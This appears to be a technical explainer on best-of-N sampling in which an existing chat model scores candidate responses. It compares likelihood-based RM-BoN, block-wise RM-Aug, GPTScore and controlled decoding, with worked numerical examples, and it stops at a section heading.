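# Using a chat model or other stronger or specialised model as the reward model for best-of-N selection

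## Sampling, scoring and choosing a response

Best-of-N sampling is a way to get better responses from a language model without changing the model. The model generates N responses to the same prompt, a scoring model gives each one a score, and the user sees only the response with the highest score. Developers often train a model solely to score responses. They can also use an existing model, such as the kind of chat model behind ChatGPT, and use the probabilities it computes or the grade it writes as the score.

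### How a language model produces a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write a response, software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it picks a special token that marks the end.

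The probability of a whole response follows by multiplication. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, give the general rule for sequences. For a response y of k tokens to a prompt x it reads:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x) \times p(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \dots \times p(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

Anyone who ranks responses by their probability has to choose between the sum and the average of the token log-probabilities, and the choice can change which response ranks first. For example, a response with three tokens of probability 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has an overall probability of 0.18, while a response with two hundred tokens, each of probability 0.8, has an overall probability of about 4 in 10²⁰. Numbers that small are awkward to handle, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The sum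 is about −1.7 for the short response and −44.6 for the long one, so the short response ranks first. Dividing each sum by the number of tokens gives averages of −0.57 for the short response and −0.22 for the long one, which puts the long response first.

Repeated runs give different responses because the software draws each token at random, and one different token early on can change the rest of the text. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. If three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, while a temperature of 0.7 changes them to roughly 0.69, 0.26 and 0.05. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so every run gives the same response (small numerical differences aside) and there is nothing to choose from. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026),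 which has the same title as the survey, puts common settings for this kind of work between 0.7 and 1.0.

The meaning of the probabilities depends on how developers trained the model. A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. In an example from Lambert, Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B Base received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organizations, a treaty on plant varieties and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training that base model further, replied in two sentences that Bush was the president and that he served from January 2001 to January 2009.

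Tülu is a chat model, meaning a base model that developers have trained further on instructions and human preferences to act as an assistant. Tülu and the base model can each assign a probability to any text, including text that neither of them produced. In the base model, a high probability means, roughly, that such text tends to follow such a prompt in the pretraining data. The further training moves probability towards responses that people rated well, so a chat model's probabilities might also work as a measure of quality, although they still reflect what the model learned in pretraining about which phrases are common.

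### Generator, scorer and the rule of choice

Best-of-N has two roles in it. The generator is the model from which the candidate responses come. The scorer is the model whose number or verdict decides which candidate to keep. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. With candidates y₁ to y_N, the rule is:

$$y^* = \arg\max_{i \in \{1,\dots,N\}} r(x, y_i)$$

Best-of-N returns the candidate with the highest score. Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?", N is four, and the scorer gives these numbers.

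| Candidate | What it contains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | A correct answer in half a sentence, with no explanation | 0.3 |
| y₂ | A correct explanation of how air scatters blue light | 0.8 |
| y₃ | The same explanation, followed by a digression on sunsets | 0.6 |
| y₄ | The claim that the sky reflects the sea | 0.4 |

The user receives y₂. Adding ten to every score or halving them all would not change this choice, because only the order of the scores matters. The table also contains a mistake, because the false answer scores higher than the curt correct one. The mistake does no harm here because y₂ scores higher than both, but if the generator had produced only y₁ and y₄, the user would have received the false answer.

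The scorer can only choose among the responses the generator produces, so a larger N helps by making it more likely that at least one is excellent. If one response in ten is excellent and the scorer always ranks an excellent response first, the chosen response is excellent 34% of the time with four samples, 81% with sixteen, and almost always with sixty-four. But real scorers make mistakes, and a larger N also produces more responses that they score wrongly. Past some point, increasing N can therefore make the chosen responses worse, which is called over-optimisation.

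*Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) describes practical advantages of keeping the generator and scorer separate. Best-of-N selection needs only the generator's text, so it works with a commercial model whose weights are secret. When people's preferences change, the operator has to update the scorer but doesn't have to retrain the generator, which is the expensive part to train.

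### The first uses, on summaries and web research

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the procedure as an easier alternative to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by adjusting its weights to raise its score. They wanted to generate short Reddit post summaries that people would like. To score the summaries, they first built a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a single number for how good the response is.

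Their recipe is still the standard one. They took a language model that could already write summaries and added a new final layer that outputs one number instead of next-token probabilities. They then showed human labellers pairs of summaries of the same post and recorded which one each labeller chose. Where y_w is the summary that the labeller chose and y_l the other, training lowers the quantity

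$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

which shrinks as the chosen summary's score rises above the other's. The function σ turns a gap between scores into a probability. A gap of zero means even odds, and a gap of one point means that a labeller should choose the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time. Only gaps enter the formula, so nothing in the comparisons fixes where zero lies. Stiennon and colleagues set it by hand, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

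They sampled N summaries at temperature 0.7, with N ranging from 8 to 512, and kept the one the reward model scored highest. They described the result as a "mildly optimized policy requiring no training", where a "policy" is a model seen as a way of choosing outputs. The degree of optimization can be measured with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution over responses is from another and is zero when the two are identical. It is calculated by dividing a response's probability under the first distribution by its probability under the second, taking the logarithm, and averaging the result over responses drawn from the first.

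A toy case makes it concrete. A generator has only two possible answers, A and B, each with probability one half, and the scorer always ranks A higher. Best-of-2 returns B only when both draws are B, so A now comes out 75% of the time. The KL divergence between this new distribution and the old one is 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5), or about 0.13. For long texts, where two draws practically never coincide, a formula needs only N:

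$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Stiennon and colleagues computed a KL divergence from the original model of 1.2 for N = 8 and 5.2 for N = 512. Their two final models trained by reinforcement learning had divergences of 14 and 18, so even best-of-512 sampling stayed much closer to the original model.

A year later, *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to search the web and answer questions with references. The system sampled 4, 16 or 64 complete attempts at a question, including the browsing, and kept the answer that a reward model ranked highest. With the largest generator and 64 attempts, human raters preferred the selected answer to an unselected one from the same model 68% of the time. The figure for reinforcement learning against the same reward model was 58%, and combining it with selection improved little on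 selection alone. Raters also preferred the selected answers to those of the people who had demonstrated the task to the model 56% of the time.

The comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven because 64 attempts use far more computation per question than one. Nakano and colleagues list this first among the possible reasons for the gap. Another possible reason they give relates more to the division into two roles. A model browsing the web cannot tell in advance which page will be useful, but 64 attempts can visit many more pages, and the scorer compares the results with hindsight.

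Both papers chose responses for people to read or rate, which remains one use of the method. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a query, often rely on related techniques. The other use is to pick training data. Stiennon and colleagues sent best-of-8 summaries back to their labellers and added 1,426 of the resulting labels to the training set of their next reward model. Jinnai and colleagues used selection to build pairs of better and worse responses for preference training. A developer can also fine-tune the generator on the selected responses, so that it learns to produce similar ones at the first attempt. Lambert reserves the name "rejection sampling" for this last practice, but Nakano and colleagues used it for plain best-of-N, so the term can mean either.

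Selecting training data can require more of a scorer than choosing a response for a user. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four responses to each. Taking the best response per prompt keeps one for every prompt, while taking the five highest scores overall keeps two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. The second method makes sense only if a score of 0.7 means the same thing on every prompt, which may not be true of a scorer that ranks responses well within each prompt.

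### Four kinds of score

Nothing in the rule says where r has to come from. Four sources matter when the scorer is an existing model.

The likelihood score is the log-probability that the scorer assigns to the candidate, summed or averaged over its tokens. The scorer computes these probabilities from the generator's text and writes nothing itself. RM-BoN uses a chat model in this way. Early evidence suggested that likelihood was a poor guide to quality. On pairs of summaries from models trained with human feedback, Stiennon and colleagues found that log-probability agreed with human choices half the time or less, while their reward models agreed 62% of the time. Using a larger model to compute the log-probabilities did not reliably help. However, the model they used had been trained only to imitate human-written summaries, not on preferences, so a chat model's probabilities might well do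 better.

The log-ratio score is a chat model's log-probability for the response minus the log-probability under a reference model, typically the same model before preference training. A stock phrase to which both models assign high probability adds little to the score, so the score mostly reflects the later training, which ought to capture preferences. The argument for this score is stronger when the chat model was trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which doesn't use a separate reward model. The DPO objective, which Jinnai and colleagues reproduce, uses this log-ratio, multiplied by a constant, where a reward model's training objective uses the reward model's score.

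A verdict comes from a judge, a chat model prompted to grade a response or compare several. Using a judge requires only text input and output, but the two probability scores require the scorer's token probabilities for text that another model wrote, and many commercial services do not supply these. Liu and colleagues treat judges as stand-ins for human raters and say developers should check both how closely the judges match human judgement and how their biases affect whatever is built on them.

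The trained reward is the output of a reward model like the one for summaries. Getting such a model requires preference data and a training run, unless someone has already published a suitable one.

Whether a trained reward model or a chat model acting as judge is the better scorer depends on the prompt. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of scorer, mostly on prompts with one correct response and three wrong ones, where guessing succeeds 25% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2, a trained reward model with only 8 billion parameters, ranked first with an average of 84.1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose chat model acting as judge, averaged 79.5. Gemini led on mathematics by 89.8 to 77.6, but Skywork-Reward-V2 led by 98.4 to 80.5 on spotting the response that addressed the user's request.

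Chat models were built to talk to people, and trained reward models are mostly built to supply the signal for reinforcement learning. Most were not designed to pick one response out of N, which raises the questions of what their scores measure and how much choosing by those scores helps.

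## Scoring whole responses by a chat model's token probabilities

RM-BoN (short for "reward model" and "best-of-N") is the simplest way to turn an existing chat model into a scorer. A base model writes several responses, a chat model computes the probability of each, and the user gets the most probable one. The method uses the chat model as the reward model instead of training one.

*Instantly Learning Preference Alignment via In-context DPO* (Song, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares its own method, ICDPO, with an RM-BoN baseline. ICDPO puts a few example dialogues into a base model's prompt before it answers, while RM-BoN has a stronger model choose among the base model's ordinary responses. The generators were three base models of about 7 billion parameters each (LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B), and the scorer was always LLaMA2-7B-chat, the chat version of LLaMA-2-7B.

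### From candidates to scores

The procedure has five steps:

1. Sample N responses to the prompt from the base model.
2. Join the prompt and one of the responses into a single text, in the layout that the chat model expects.
3. Run the chat model once over this text and read off the probability of every token in the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it.
4. Combine these probabilities into one number.
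5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other responses and return the one with the highest number.

The third step takes only one run of the chat model (a forward pass), whereas writing a sixty-token response takes sixty. Because the text already exists, the model can process all its positions at once and give a probability distribution for the next token at each one. The software then looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next. If a response begins "Air scatters", the chat model might give "Air" a probability of only 0.05, because its own answers usually open with "The", and then give "scatters" 0.3. The software records both values. If the scorer divides text into tokens differently from the generator, the software first splits the response into the scorer's tokens.

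The layout in the second step matters because developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, with special markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's. The operator has to put the candidate in the assistant's turn. Without the markers, the chat model still returns probabilities, but they may reflect how a document would continue more than how a good assistant would reply.

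Including the prompt's tokens doesn't affect the ranking if the score is a sum, because they add the same amount for every candidate, but it can change the ranking if the score is an average over the whole text. The score should also include the end-of-response token, because its probability is the only term that directly penalises a response for stopping mid-thought.

Song and colleagues leave most of these details open. In their appendix on baselines, they say only that RM-BoN uses an external scoring model to select the best of several samples, and they give no value for N, prompt layout or formula. They used three responses per prompt for ICDPO and for testing how well LLaMA2-chat and other scorers rank responses, so three is a reasonable guess for RM-BoN, though much smaller than the 16 or 64 attempts in WebGPT. They print the prompt layouts for ICDPO, which ask for a "polite/harmless/helpful/honest"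 response, but none for RM-BoN, and they refer readers to their released code for more.

### GPTScore and the criterion in the prompt

The idea of grading text by its probability is older than RM-BoN. Song and colleagues credit their scorer to Fu, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScore*, who wanted a way to grade text for any quality that a user can describe, without training a model for it. Their score is

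$$\mathrm{GPTScore}(h \mid d, a, S) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} w_t \log p\big(h_t \mid h_{<t},\, T(d, a, S)\big)$$

Here h is the text to grade, with m tokens, and w_t is the weight of token t. The template T builds a prompt from a task description d, a definition a of the quality to grade, and the context S, such as the source article for a summary.

GPTScore adds the definition a to plain likelihood. To grade a summary for fluency, Fu and colleagues placed the request "Generate a fluent and grammatical summary for the following text" before the article and measured the probability of the summary as the continuation. A clumsy summary should be less likely after a request for fluent text than without one. To grade the same summary for relevance, the user rewrites the request and runs the model again.

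Fu and colleagues tested this with 19 models, from 80 million to 175 billion parameters, by comparing the scores with human ratings. Their measure for most of the tests was the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 100, on the scale they print, when the order is the same and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Some of the averages over models were:

| Task and quality | No instruction | With instruction | With instruction and examples |
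|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: coherence | 38.0 | 40.2 | not given |
| Summaries: relevance | 31.3 | 32.2 | not given |
| Translation: accuracy | 27.4 | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| Translation: fluency | 10.2 | 11.1 | 16.0 |
| Text from data (BAGEL): fluency | 35.8 | 37.6 | 41.6 |
| Text from data (SFRES): informativeness | 25.5 | 24.7 | 24.0 |

The instruction usually improves agreement with human raters, but only by a point or two, and most of the agreement was there without it. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt often helped more than the instruction did. In the last row, both made the score slightly worse. On this evidence, naming a criterion in the prompt shifts the likelihood a little towards that criterion, but the rest of the score still depends on whatever likelihood measured before. An operator could easily add a request for helpful and harmless answers to RM-BoN's prompt, but it would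 probably change few choices.

Stiennon and colleagues got their poor results with log-probability from a model without preference training, which left open whether a chat model's preference training would help. Fu and colleagues also compared two versions of GPT-3 of the same size, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-003, the second of which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. On ratings of whole dialogues, the average correlation was 54.3 for text-davinci-001 and 13.5 for text-davinci-003. On single turns of dialogue, the gap was smaller, 38.3 against 32.8. On summaries, text-davinci-003 did significantly better. The published version of *GPTScore* (Fu, Ng and colleagues, 2024) concludes that text-davinci-003 did worse in most settings.

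The reversal may be related to how Fu and colleagues computed the correlations. For summaries, they ranked the outputs of different systems for each article and averaged over articles. For dialogue, they pooled the scores from all conversations and computed one correlation, which required scores to be comparable across conversations. Best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt, so the summary test is the closer match, which makes the result for text-davinci-003 more encouraging. But the tasks differ in many other ways, and RM-BoN mostly scores dialogue, so the comparison gives no firm reason to think preference training makes a model's likelihood a better score.

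### Sum, mean and a formula that cannot be right

Fu and colleagues write that they treat each token equally, which still allows two formulas. With every weight equal to 1, GPTScore is the sum of the log-probabilities. With every weight equal to 1/m, it is their mean. Song and colleagues don't settle which one RM-BoN uses. Their only general definition of a response's score is Equation 9:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{i} P_{\pi}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

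Equation 9 adds the token probabilities of y, and the paper calls this sum the probability of generating y. The probability of a sequence is the product of its token probabilities. The sum exceeds 1 after a few likely tokens, so it cannot be a probability.

Whether token log-probabilities are summed or averaged can change which response scores higher. Suppose response A has 10 tokens with a log-probability of −0.8 each (a probability of about 0.45), and response B has 60 tokens with a log-probability of −0.5 each (about 0.61). A has the higher sum, −8 against −30, but B has the higher average.

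| Formula | A (10 tokens) | B (60 tokens) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of log-probabilities | −8 | −30 | A |
| Mean log-probability | −0.8 | −0.5 | B |
| Sum of probabilities, as in Equation 9 | 4.5 | 36.4 | B |

B scores highest under both of the last two formulas, under the mean because its tokens are more probable and under Equation 9 largely because it has six times as many tokens. Suppose a third response, C, has 70 tokens with a log-probability of −2 each, which means the chat model gives each token a probability of only 0.14. C ranks last by the sum of log-probabilities (−140) and by the mean (−2), but its Equation 9 score of 9.5 puts it above A. Equation 9 adds up probabilities, which are all positive, so every extra token raises the score, however unlikely the token is.

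Equation 9 is most likely a misprint for the product. It could instead be missing a logarithm, but the formula that uses it takes a logarithm afterwards, which fits a product better. The same equation appears in the paper's preprint, *ICDPO* (Song, Fan and colleagues, 2024).

Even if their software did compute the printed sum, the sum would harm ICDPO less than RM-BoN. ICDPO divides a response's score with the example dialogues in the prompt by its score without them. Both sums run over the same tokens, so the number of tokens cancels, leaving a ratio of average token probabilities. RM-BoN doesn't divide by a second score, so with Equation 9 it would tend to favour the longest candidate.

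Song and colleagues correct for length elsewhere. In one experiment in the preprint, they define the score as the n-th root of the response's probability. If n is the number of tokens, the logarithm of that root is the mean log-probability. They justify the root by saying it matches the definition in DPO (direct preference optimisation), but the DPO derivation they reproduce contains no root. In an appendix to the 2025 paper, they measure how well various responses fit a model, and explicitly use the mean so that length does not affect the result. These examples don't establish which formula they used for RM-BoN, so anyone who repeats the baseline has to choose one and should report it.

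Whether token log-probabilities are summed or averaged usually has a large effect on the ranking. Suppose the candidates for one prompt run from 20 to 100 tokens and average about −0.5 per token. Their sums then range from −10 to −50, a 40-point spread due to length alone. A 60-token candidate whose wording scores 0.1 better per token gains only 6 points. Unless the candidates have similar lengths, ranking by the sum mostly orders them from shortest to longest, and sampling more candidates adds more very short ones to the pool.

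A compromise is to divide the sum by the length raised to a power α between 0 and 1:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{|y|^{\alpha}} \sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

At α = 0 this is the sum, and at α = 1 it is the mean. In the example, A scores higher until α reaches about 0.74, and B scores higher above that. No value of α is right for every use, so an operator who uses this method needs some human ratings, or another trusted measure, to choose one.

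### What a high likelihood rewards

Dividing by length removes the sum's bias toward short responses, but adding a token still raises the mean whenever that token's log-probability is above the current average, whether or not it tells the reader anything. For example, suppose a 30-token response averages −0.8 and is given a stock six-token opening, such as a compliment on the question. If the chat model often opens this way, those six tokens might average −0.1. The mean then rises from −0.80 to −0.68 (assuming the rest of the response stays as probable as before), although the response is no better. The same opening lowers the sum only slightly, from −24 to −24.6.

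Repetition is a more extreme case, because a language model can predict the next repetition of a sentence almost perfectly once the sentence has appeared two or three times. Suppose a 20-token sentence averages −1.0 per token the first time, then appears four more times at −0.05 per token. The mean over all 100 tokens is −0.24, far above the −1.0 of the sentence alone. Base models sometimes produce such loops, so RM-BoN's candidates can include them.

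Specific information tends to lower the score. A name, date or figure that the chat model could not have predicted may have a probability of 0.01, and its log-probability of −4.6 lowers the score as much as 46 tokens at −0.1 each. This is fair when the detail is wrong, but it also penalises details that are correct but obscure, and a vague response avoids this penalty. A common misconception in familiar words can also score higher than a correct explanation in unusual ones.

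A response's likelihood also depends on how many ways there are to say the same thing. If a good answer has ten equally likely wordings, they split its probability, so each one's summed log-probability is 2.3 lower than if the answer had only one wording. A refusal in a chat model's habitual words is close to having only one wording. RM-BoN scores each wording separately and doesn't add up the probabilities of responses that mean the same thing.

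A chat model also assigns higher likelihood to text that resembles its own. Song and colleagues found a related effect when they compared example responses for ICDPO from LLaMA2-chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. A separate reward model rated GPT-3.5-turbo's responses higher, with an average of 89.89 against 83.57, yet ICDPO worked better with LLaMA2-chat's. They then measured each base model's average negative log-probability on the two sets, and all three assigned clearly higher probability to LLaMA2-chat's responses. They attribute this to those responses being closer to what open models such as LLaMA produce.

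Ranking by mean log-probability would therefore have placed the set with the lower reward-model rating first. This result does not show how LLaMA2-chat would rank candidates for a single prompt, because the probabilities came from base models and the difference in rating was modest (the original responses to the same prompts averaged −11.70). Still, likelihood is by its nature higher for familiar text, so scoring with a chat model should also favour such text.

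Some of this preference is intended. RM-BoN works only if the chat model's way of answering is a reasonable proxy for what people like, and a candidate that resembles a good assistant's answer should score well. But the score rises with any resemblance to the chat model's answers, including phrasing and habitual caution that people may not like.

Raising N makes the tendency stronger. When the score is the sum of log-probabilities, RM-BoN approaches the chat model's most probable response, among those the base model can produce, as N grows. That response may be very short or very bland. A chat model in normal use samples its response instead, and a typical sample contains some tokens that were not the most likely choice, as informative text usually does. A common remedy is the log-ratio score, which subtracts the log-probability under a reference model.

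### Access to the token probabilities

Song and colleagues could not use GPT-3.5-turbo as a scorer because its interface returned probabilities only for tokens the model itself had generated. When they sent it a prompt together with a candidate, it continued the candidate and returned probabilities for the continuation alone. They therefore ran RM-BoN only with LLaMA2-chat, which they had on their own machines, where software can read the probabilities at every position.

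In 2023, Fu and colleagues used OpenAI's earlier, more open interface to score existing text with several versions of GPT-3, including the two davinci models. An undated question on OpenAI's developer forum, *Getting log probability of the sentence*, includes an error message that gives a clue to how this worked. A user had requested a completion of length zero, and according to the message, they also had to request token probabilities. With that setting, the model would apparently write nothing and return the log-probabilities of the text it had received, which is what RM-BoN requires.

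Providers change their interfaces, so an operator who plans to use a commercial scorer should check whether the service returns log-probabilities for the input. A service that advertises log-probabilities may return them only for the output. An operator with the hardware to run a downloadable model can compute the input log-probabilities directly.

If a service returns probabilities only for the tokens it generates, the operator can still score a candidate one token at a time, though this is slow. The operator sends the prompt and the candidate's tokens so far, requests one more token with the probabilities of the most likely alternatives, looks up the candidate's actual next token in that list, and repeats this for every position. Three candidates of 60 tokens each would take 180 requests, whereas a local model needs three forward passes. The method fails if the service does not support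 continuing a partial assistant turn. It also gives no probability for tokens missing from the list of alternatives, and these are the least probable tokens, which have the largest effect on the summed log probability.

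## Choosing block by block while the response is being written

RM-BoN chooses only after the candidates are complete, so the generator finishes even those that go wrong in the first sentence. RM-Aug, the other baseline that Song and colleagues built on a chat model's probabilities, chooses many times during generation. The base model writes a few alternative blocks of text, the chat model scores them, and the software keeps the best block and continues from there.

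### The RM-Aug procedure

Let K be the number of alternative blocks and M the number of tokens in each.

1. Start with the prompt and an empty response.
2. Sample K continuations of M tokens from the base model, all starting from the current partial response.
3. Score each continuation with the chat model as in RM-BoN, with the prompt and the partial response as context.
4. Append the continuation with the highest score and discard the others.
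5. Repeat from step 2 until the appended block contains the end-of-response token or the response reaches a length limit.

Song and colleagues' appendix on baselines defines RM-Aug only as "block-wise Best-of-N selection" by an external scorer, which is again LLaMA2-7B-chat. They give neither K nor M. They kept only dialogues with responses of up to 128 tokens, so a reasonable illustration, though not their settings, is a 128-token response split into four blocks of 32 tokens, with K = 4.

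The choice between summing and averaging log-probabilities matters less here than in RM-BoN, because all K candidates share the same partial response, which adds the same amount to every sum, and the new blocks usually have the same length. But a block that ends the response can be shorter. If one block stops after 5 tokens averaging −0.8 and another runs for all 32 tokens at −0.5, their sums are −4 and −16, so summing favours the block that stops even though its average is lower. With summed scores, RM-Aug would tend to end the response as soon as the base model sampled a block that ends it.

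### Controlled decoding and the prefix scorer

The block-by-block loop comes from controlled decoding, which Mudgal, Lee and colleagues proposed in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023). Their scorer was not a chat model. They trained a separate model, called a prefix scorer, to predict from a partial response how good the complete response will be. The quantity it should predict is the value of the partial response:

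$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{base}}\big[\, r(x, y_{\le t}, z)\,\big]$$

Here y≤t is the first t tokens of the response, z is the rest of the response as written by the base model, and r is the reward of the complete response. If the base model continues an opening many times and the complete responses have an average reward of 0.6, the opening has a value of 0.6.

Mudgal and colleagues trained prefix scorers in two ways. The first, CD-FUDGE, adapts an earlier method called FUDGE. The base model writes complete responses, a reward model scores each one, and the prefix scorer learns to predict that final score from every prefix of the response. The training loss for one response is

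$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\big(V_\theta(x, y_{\le t}) - r(x, y)\big)^2$$

where V_θ is the prefix scorer's prediction. Any single target is noisy, because a good opening can have a bad ending. But if the same opening leads to responses with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 0.5, which is the estimate of the value that the method needs.

The second way, CD-Q, uses the fact that the value of a prefix is the average value of the prefixes one token longer, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Suppose the base model gives two possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the prefix scorer currently values the resulting prefixes at 0.4 and 0.9. The target for the current prefix is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55. Only the complete response has the actual reward as its target, but over many updates the reward information spreads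 back to earlier prefixes. CD-Q can learn from responses that another model or a person wrote, although it needs the base model's probabilities to compute the targets.

An operator can use a prefix scorer at every token, multiplying the base model's probability for each possible next token by a factor that grows with that token's value. Or the operator can use it block by block, as in RM-Aug. In tests on helpful and harmless dialogue, the token-by-token version improved little on the other methods, while the block-by-block version improved the responses substantially. It still did not match ordinary best-of-N with the full reward model. The same was true of summaries.

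The likely reason is that the prefix scorers were less accurate. On 1,500 pairs of complete responses from the test set, the reward model agreed with the human choice 71% of the time, while both prefix scorers agreed 63% of the time. This was an easy test for a prefix scorer because a complete response leaves nothing to predict. Mudgal and colleagues attribute the gap to noisy training data.

### Probable openings and good endings

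RM-Aug keeps the loop but replaces the trained prefix scorer with a chat model's token probabilities. This needs no training run or reward data, but the score no longer predicts how the response will end. It measures how likely the chat model would be to begin its own response with the same opening.

The difference shows up even if the operator wants nothing more than a complete response with a high likelihood under the chat model. With the summed log-probability as the reward, the value of a partial response is

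$$V(x, y_{\le t}) = \log p_{\text{chat}}(y_{\le t} \mid x) + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{base}}\big[\log p_{\text{chat}}(z \mid x, y_{\le t})\big]$$

RM-Aug computes the first term and leaves out the second, which covers the text the base model has yet to write. It therefore chooses greedily, taking the block that scores best now regardless of what may follow. If the operator wants good responses and not just likely ones, the first term also has all the weaknesses that likelihood has as a score for whole responses.

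Suppose a user asks what gas mark 4 is in Celsius, and the base model generates two alternative opening blocks of about eight tokens each.

| Opening block | Mean log-probability under the chat model | Correct answers when the base model continues ten times |
|---|---|---|
| "Great question! Gas marks are a traditional" | −0.4 | 3 |
| "About 180 degrees. Each gas mark" | −1.5 | 10 |

RM-Aug keeps the first opening because the chat model often begins this way. A good prefix scorer trained on correctness would keep the second, giving it a value near 1 and the first 0.3. If the chat model continued from the first opening, it might give the right temperature nearly every time. But the base model writes the rest, and in this example it usually drifts into the history of British ovens or invents a figure. So an opening that usually leads to a good response from the chat model can often lead to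 a bad one when the base model continues it.

How much the second problem matters depends on how different the two models are. Controlled decoding also defines its value for one particular base model, yet it did about as well as best-of-N when Mudgal and colleagues swapped in a larger model from the same family without retraining the prefix scorer. A base model and a chat model differ in more than size, so this result may not hold for RM-Aug.

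Sometimes the opening of a response determines most of what follows. If a user asks for help with a crime, a chat model assigns a high probability to "I'm sorry, but I can't", and that opening is a fair sign that the full response will be harmless. RM-Aug should work better on such requests than on questions whose answers come late in the text.

### Four choices for the cost of four responses

In the illustration with K = 4, RM-Aug has the base model write four candidate blocks of 32 tokens at each of four points, or 512 tokens in all. RM-BoN uses the same number of tokens for four complete responses of 128 tokens, but it chooses among four candidates only once, while RM-Aug does so four times.

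With a perfect scorer, the extra choices would help a great deal. Suppose each block independently has a one in four chance of being good, and the response is good only if all four blocks are. A single response then has a 1 in 256 chance of being good, and the best of four complete responses is good 1.6% of the time. When choosing among four candidates for each block, there is a 68% chance that at least one is good, so the response is good 22% of the time. But the scorer's errors also multiply across blocks. If the scorer is only a little better than chance and picks a good block 34% of the time, the response is good only about 1.3% of the time, which is worse than the 1.6% from one accurate choice among four complete responses.

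Mudgal and colleagues found that choosing block by block gave a large gain when the reward was response length, which is easy to score unambiguously. With K = 6, it produced responses about as long as best-of-50 did, at about the same KL divergence from the base model. On helpful and harmless dialogue, with a generator already tuned by DPO, blockwise and whole-response selection performed equally well at K = 4. If a scorer trained to predict endings gains nothing over whole-response selection there, an untrained one probably wouldn't gain much. In Song and colleagues' dialogue tests, neither RM-Aug nor RM-BoN outperformed the other on all three base models.

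The generator also has to stop at the end of each block and wait for the scores. The chat model has to reread the partial response each time it scores a block, unless the software stores the model's intermediate results. Without that storage, it reads 4 × (32 + 64 + 96 + 128) = 1,280 response tokens in the illustration, against 512 for RM-BoN, and it rereads the prompt each time.

In return, the user can start reading sooner. Each block is final once the software has chosen it, so the first text can appear after the time it takes to write 32 tokens instead of 128. Mudgal and colleagues point to long texts such as essays, where waiting for several complete versions would be intolerable.

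The same finality is the method's main weakness. If the first block accepts a false premise in the question, every later candidate continues from that mistake, and the best of them may only be the most fluent. RM-BoN can still discard the whole response. In RAIN, another of Song and colleagues' baselines, the model evaluates its own partial text and rewinds when the evaluation is poor. They found it slow, at about 50 seconds per response, and tested it on only 800 prompts.

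### Block length

RM-Aug is equivalent to another method at each extreme of M. When M is the full length of the response, RM-Aug chooses once among K complete candidates, which is RM-BoN. When M is one token and K is large enough that the samples include every plausible next token, RM-Aug always appends the chat model's most probable token. The output is then the text that the chat model would write at temperature zero, and the base model has no effect on it.

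Between these ends, shorter blocks mean more choices and a greater distance from the base model. Mudgal and colleagues estimate that distance with an upper bound on the KL divergence, which multiplies the usual best-of-N formula by the number of blocks:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \left(\log K - \frac{K-1}{K}\right)\left\lceil \frac{L}{M} \right\rceil$$

L is the length of the response, and the brackets mean rounding up. For a 128-token response with K = 4, the bound is as follows.

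| Block length M | Number of choices | Tokens generated | Bound on KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1 | 512 | 0.6 |
| 32 | 4 | 512 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 512 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 128 | 512 | 81 |

The bound is loose for very short blocks, because several of the K samples will often be the same token. But with K = 4, four blocks of 32 tokens allow about as much divergence as best-of-34 on whole responses, for the same compute as best-of-4. Mudgal and colleagues looked only at divergences below 10, because above that the selected responses showed clear signs of fitting the scorer's errors. By that limit, blocks of eight tokens are already too short at K = 4.

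In their experiments on helpful and harmless dialogue, shorter blocks also generally gave a lower win rate for the same KL divergence. They tested no block longer than 32 tokens because they reasoned that the savings over best-of-N would disappear, so the results do not show which length between 32 tokens and the whole response gives the highest quality. Another reason to avoid very short blocks when scoring with a chat model's probabilities is that eight tokens may contain only a greeting, while 32 will often contain part of an answer.

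### Keeping several partial responses

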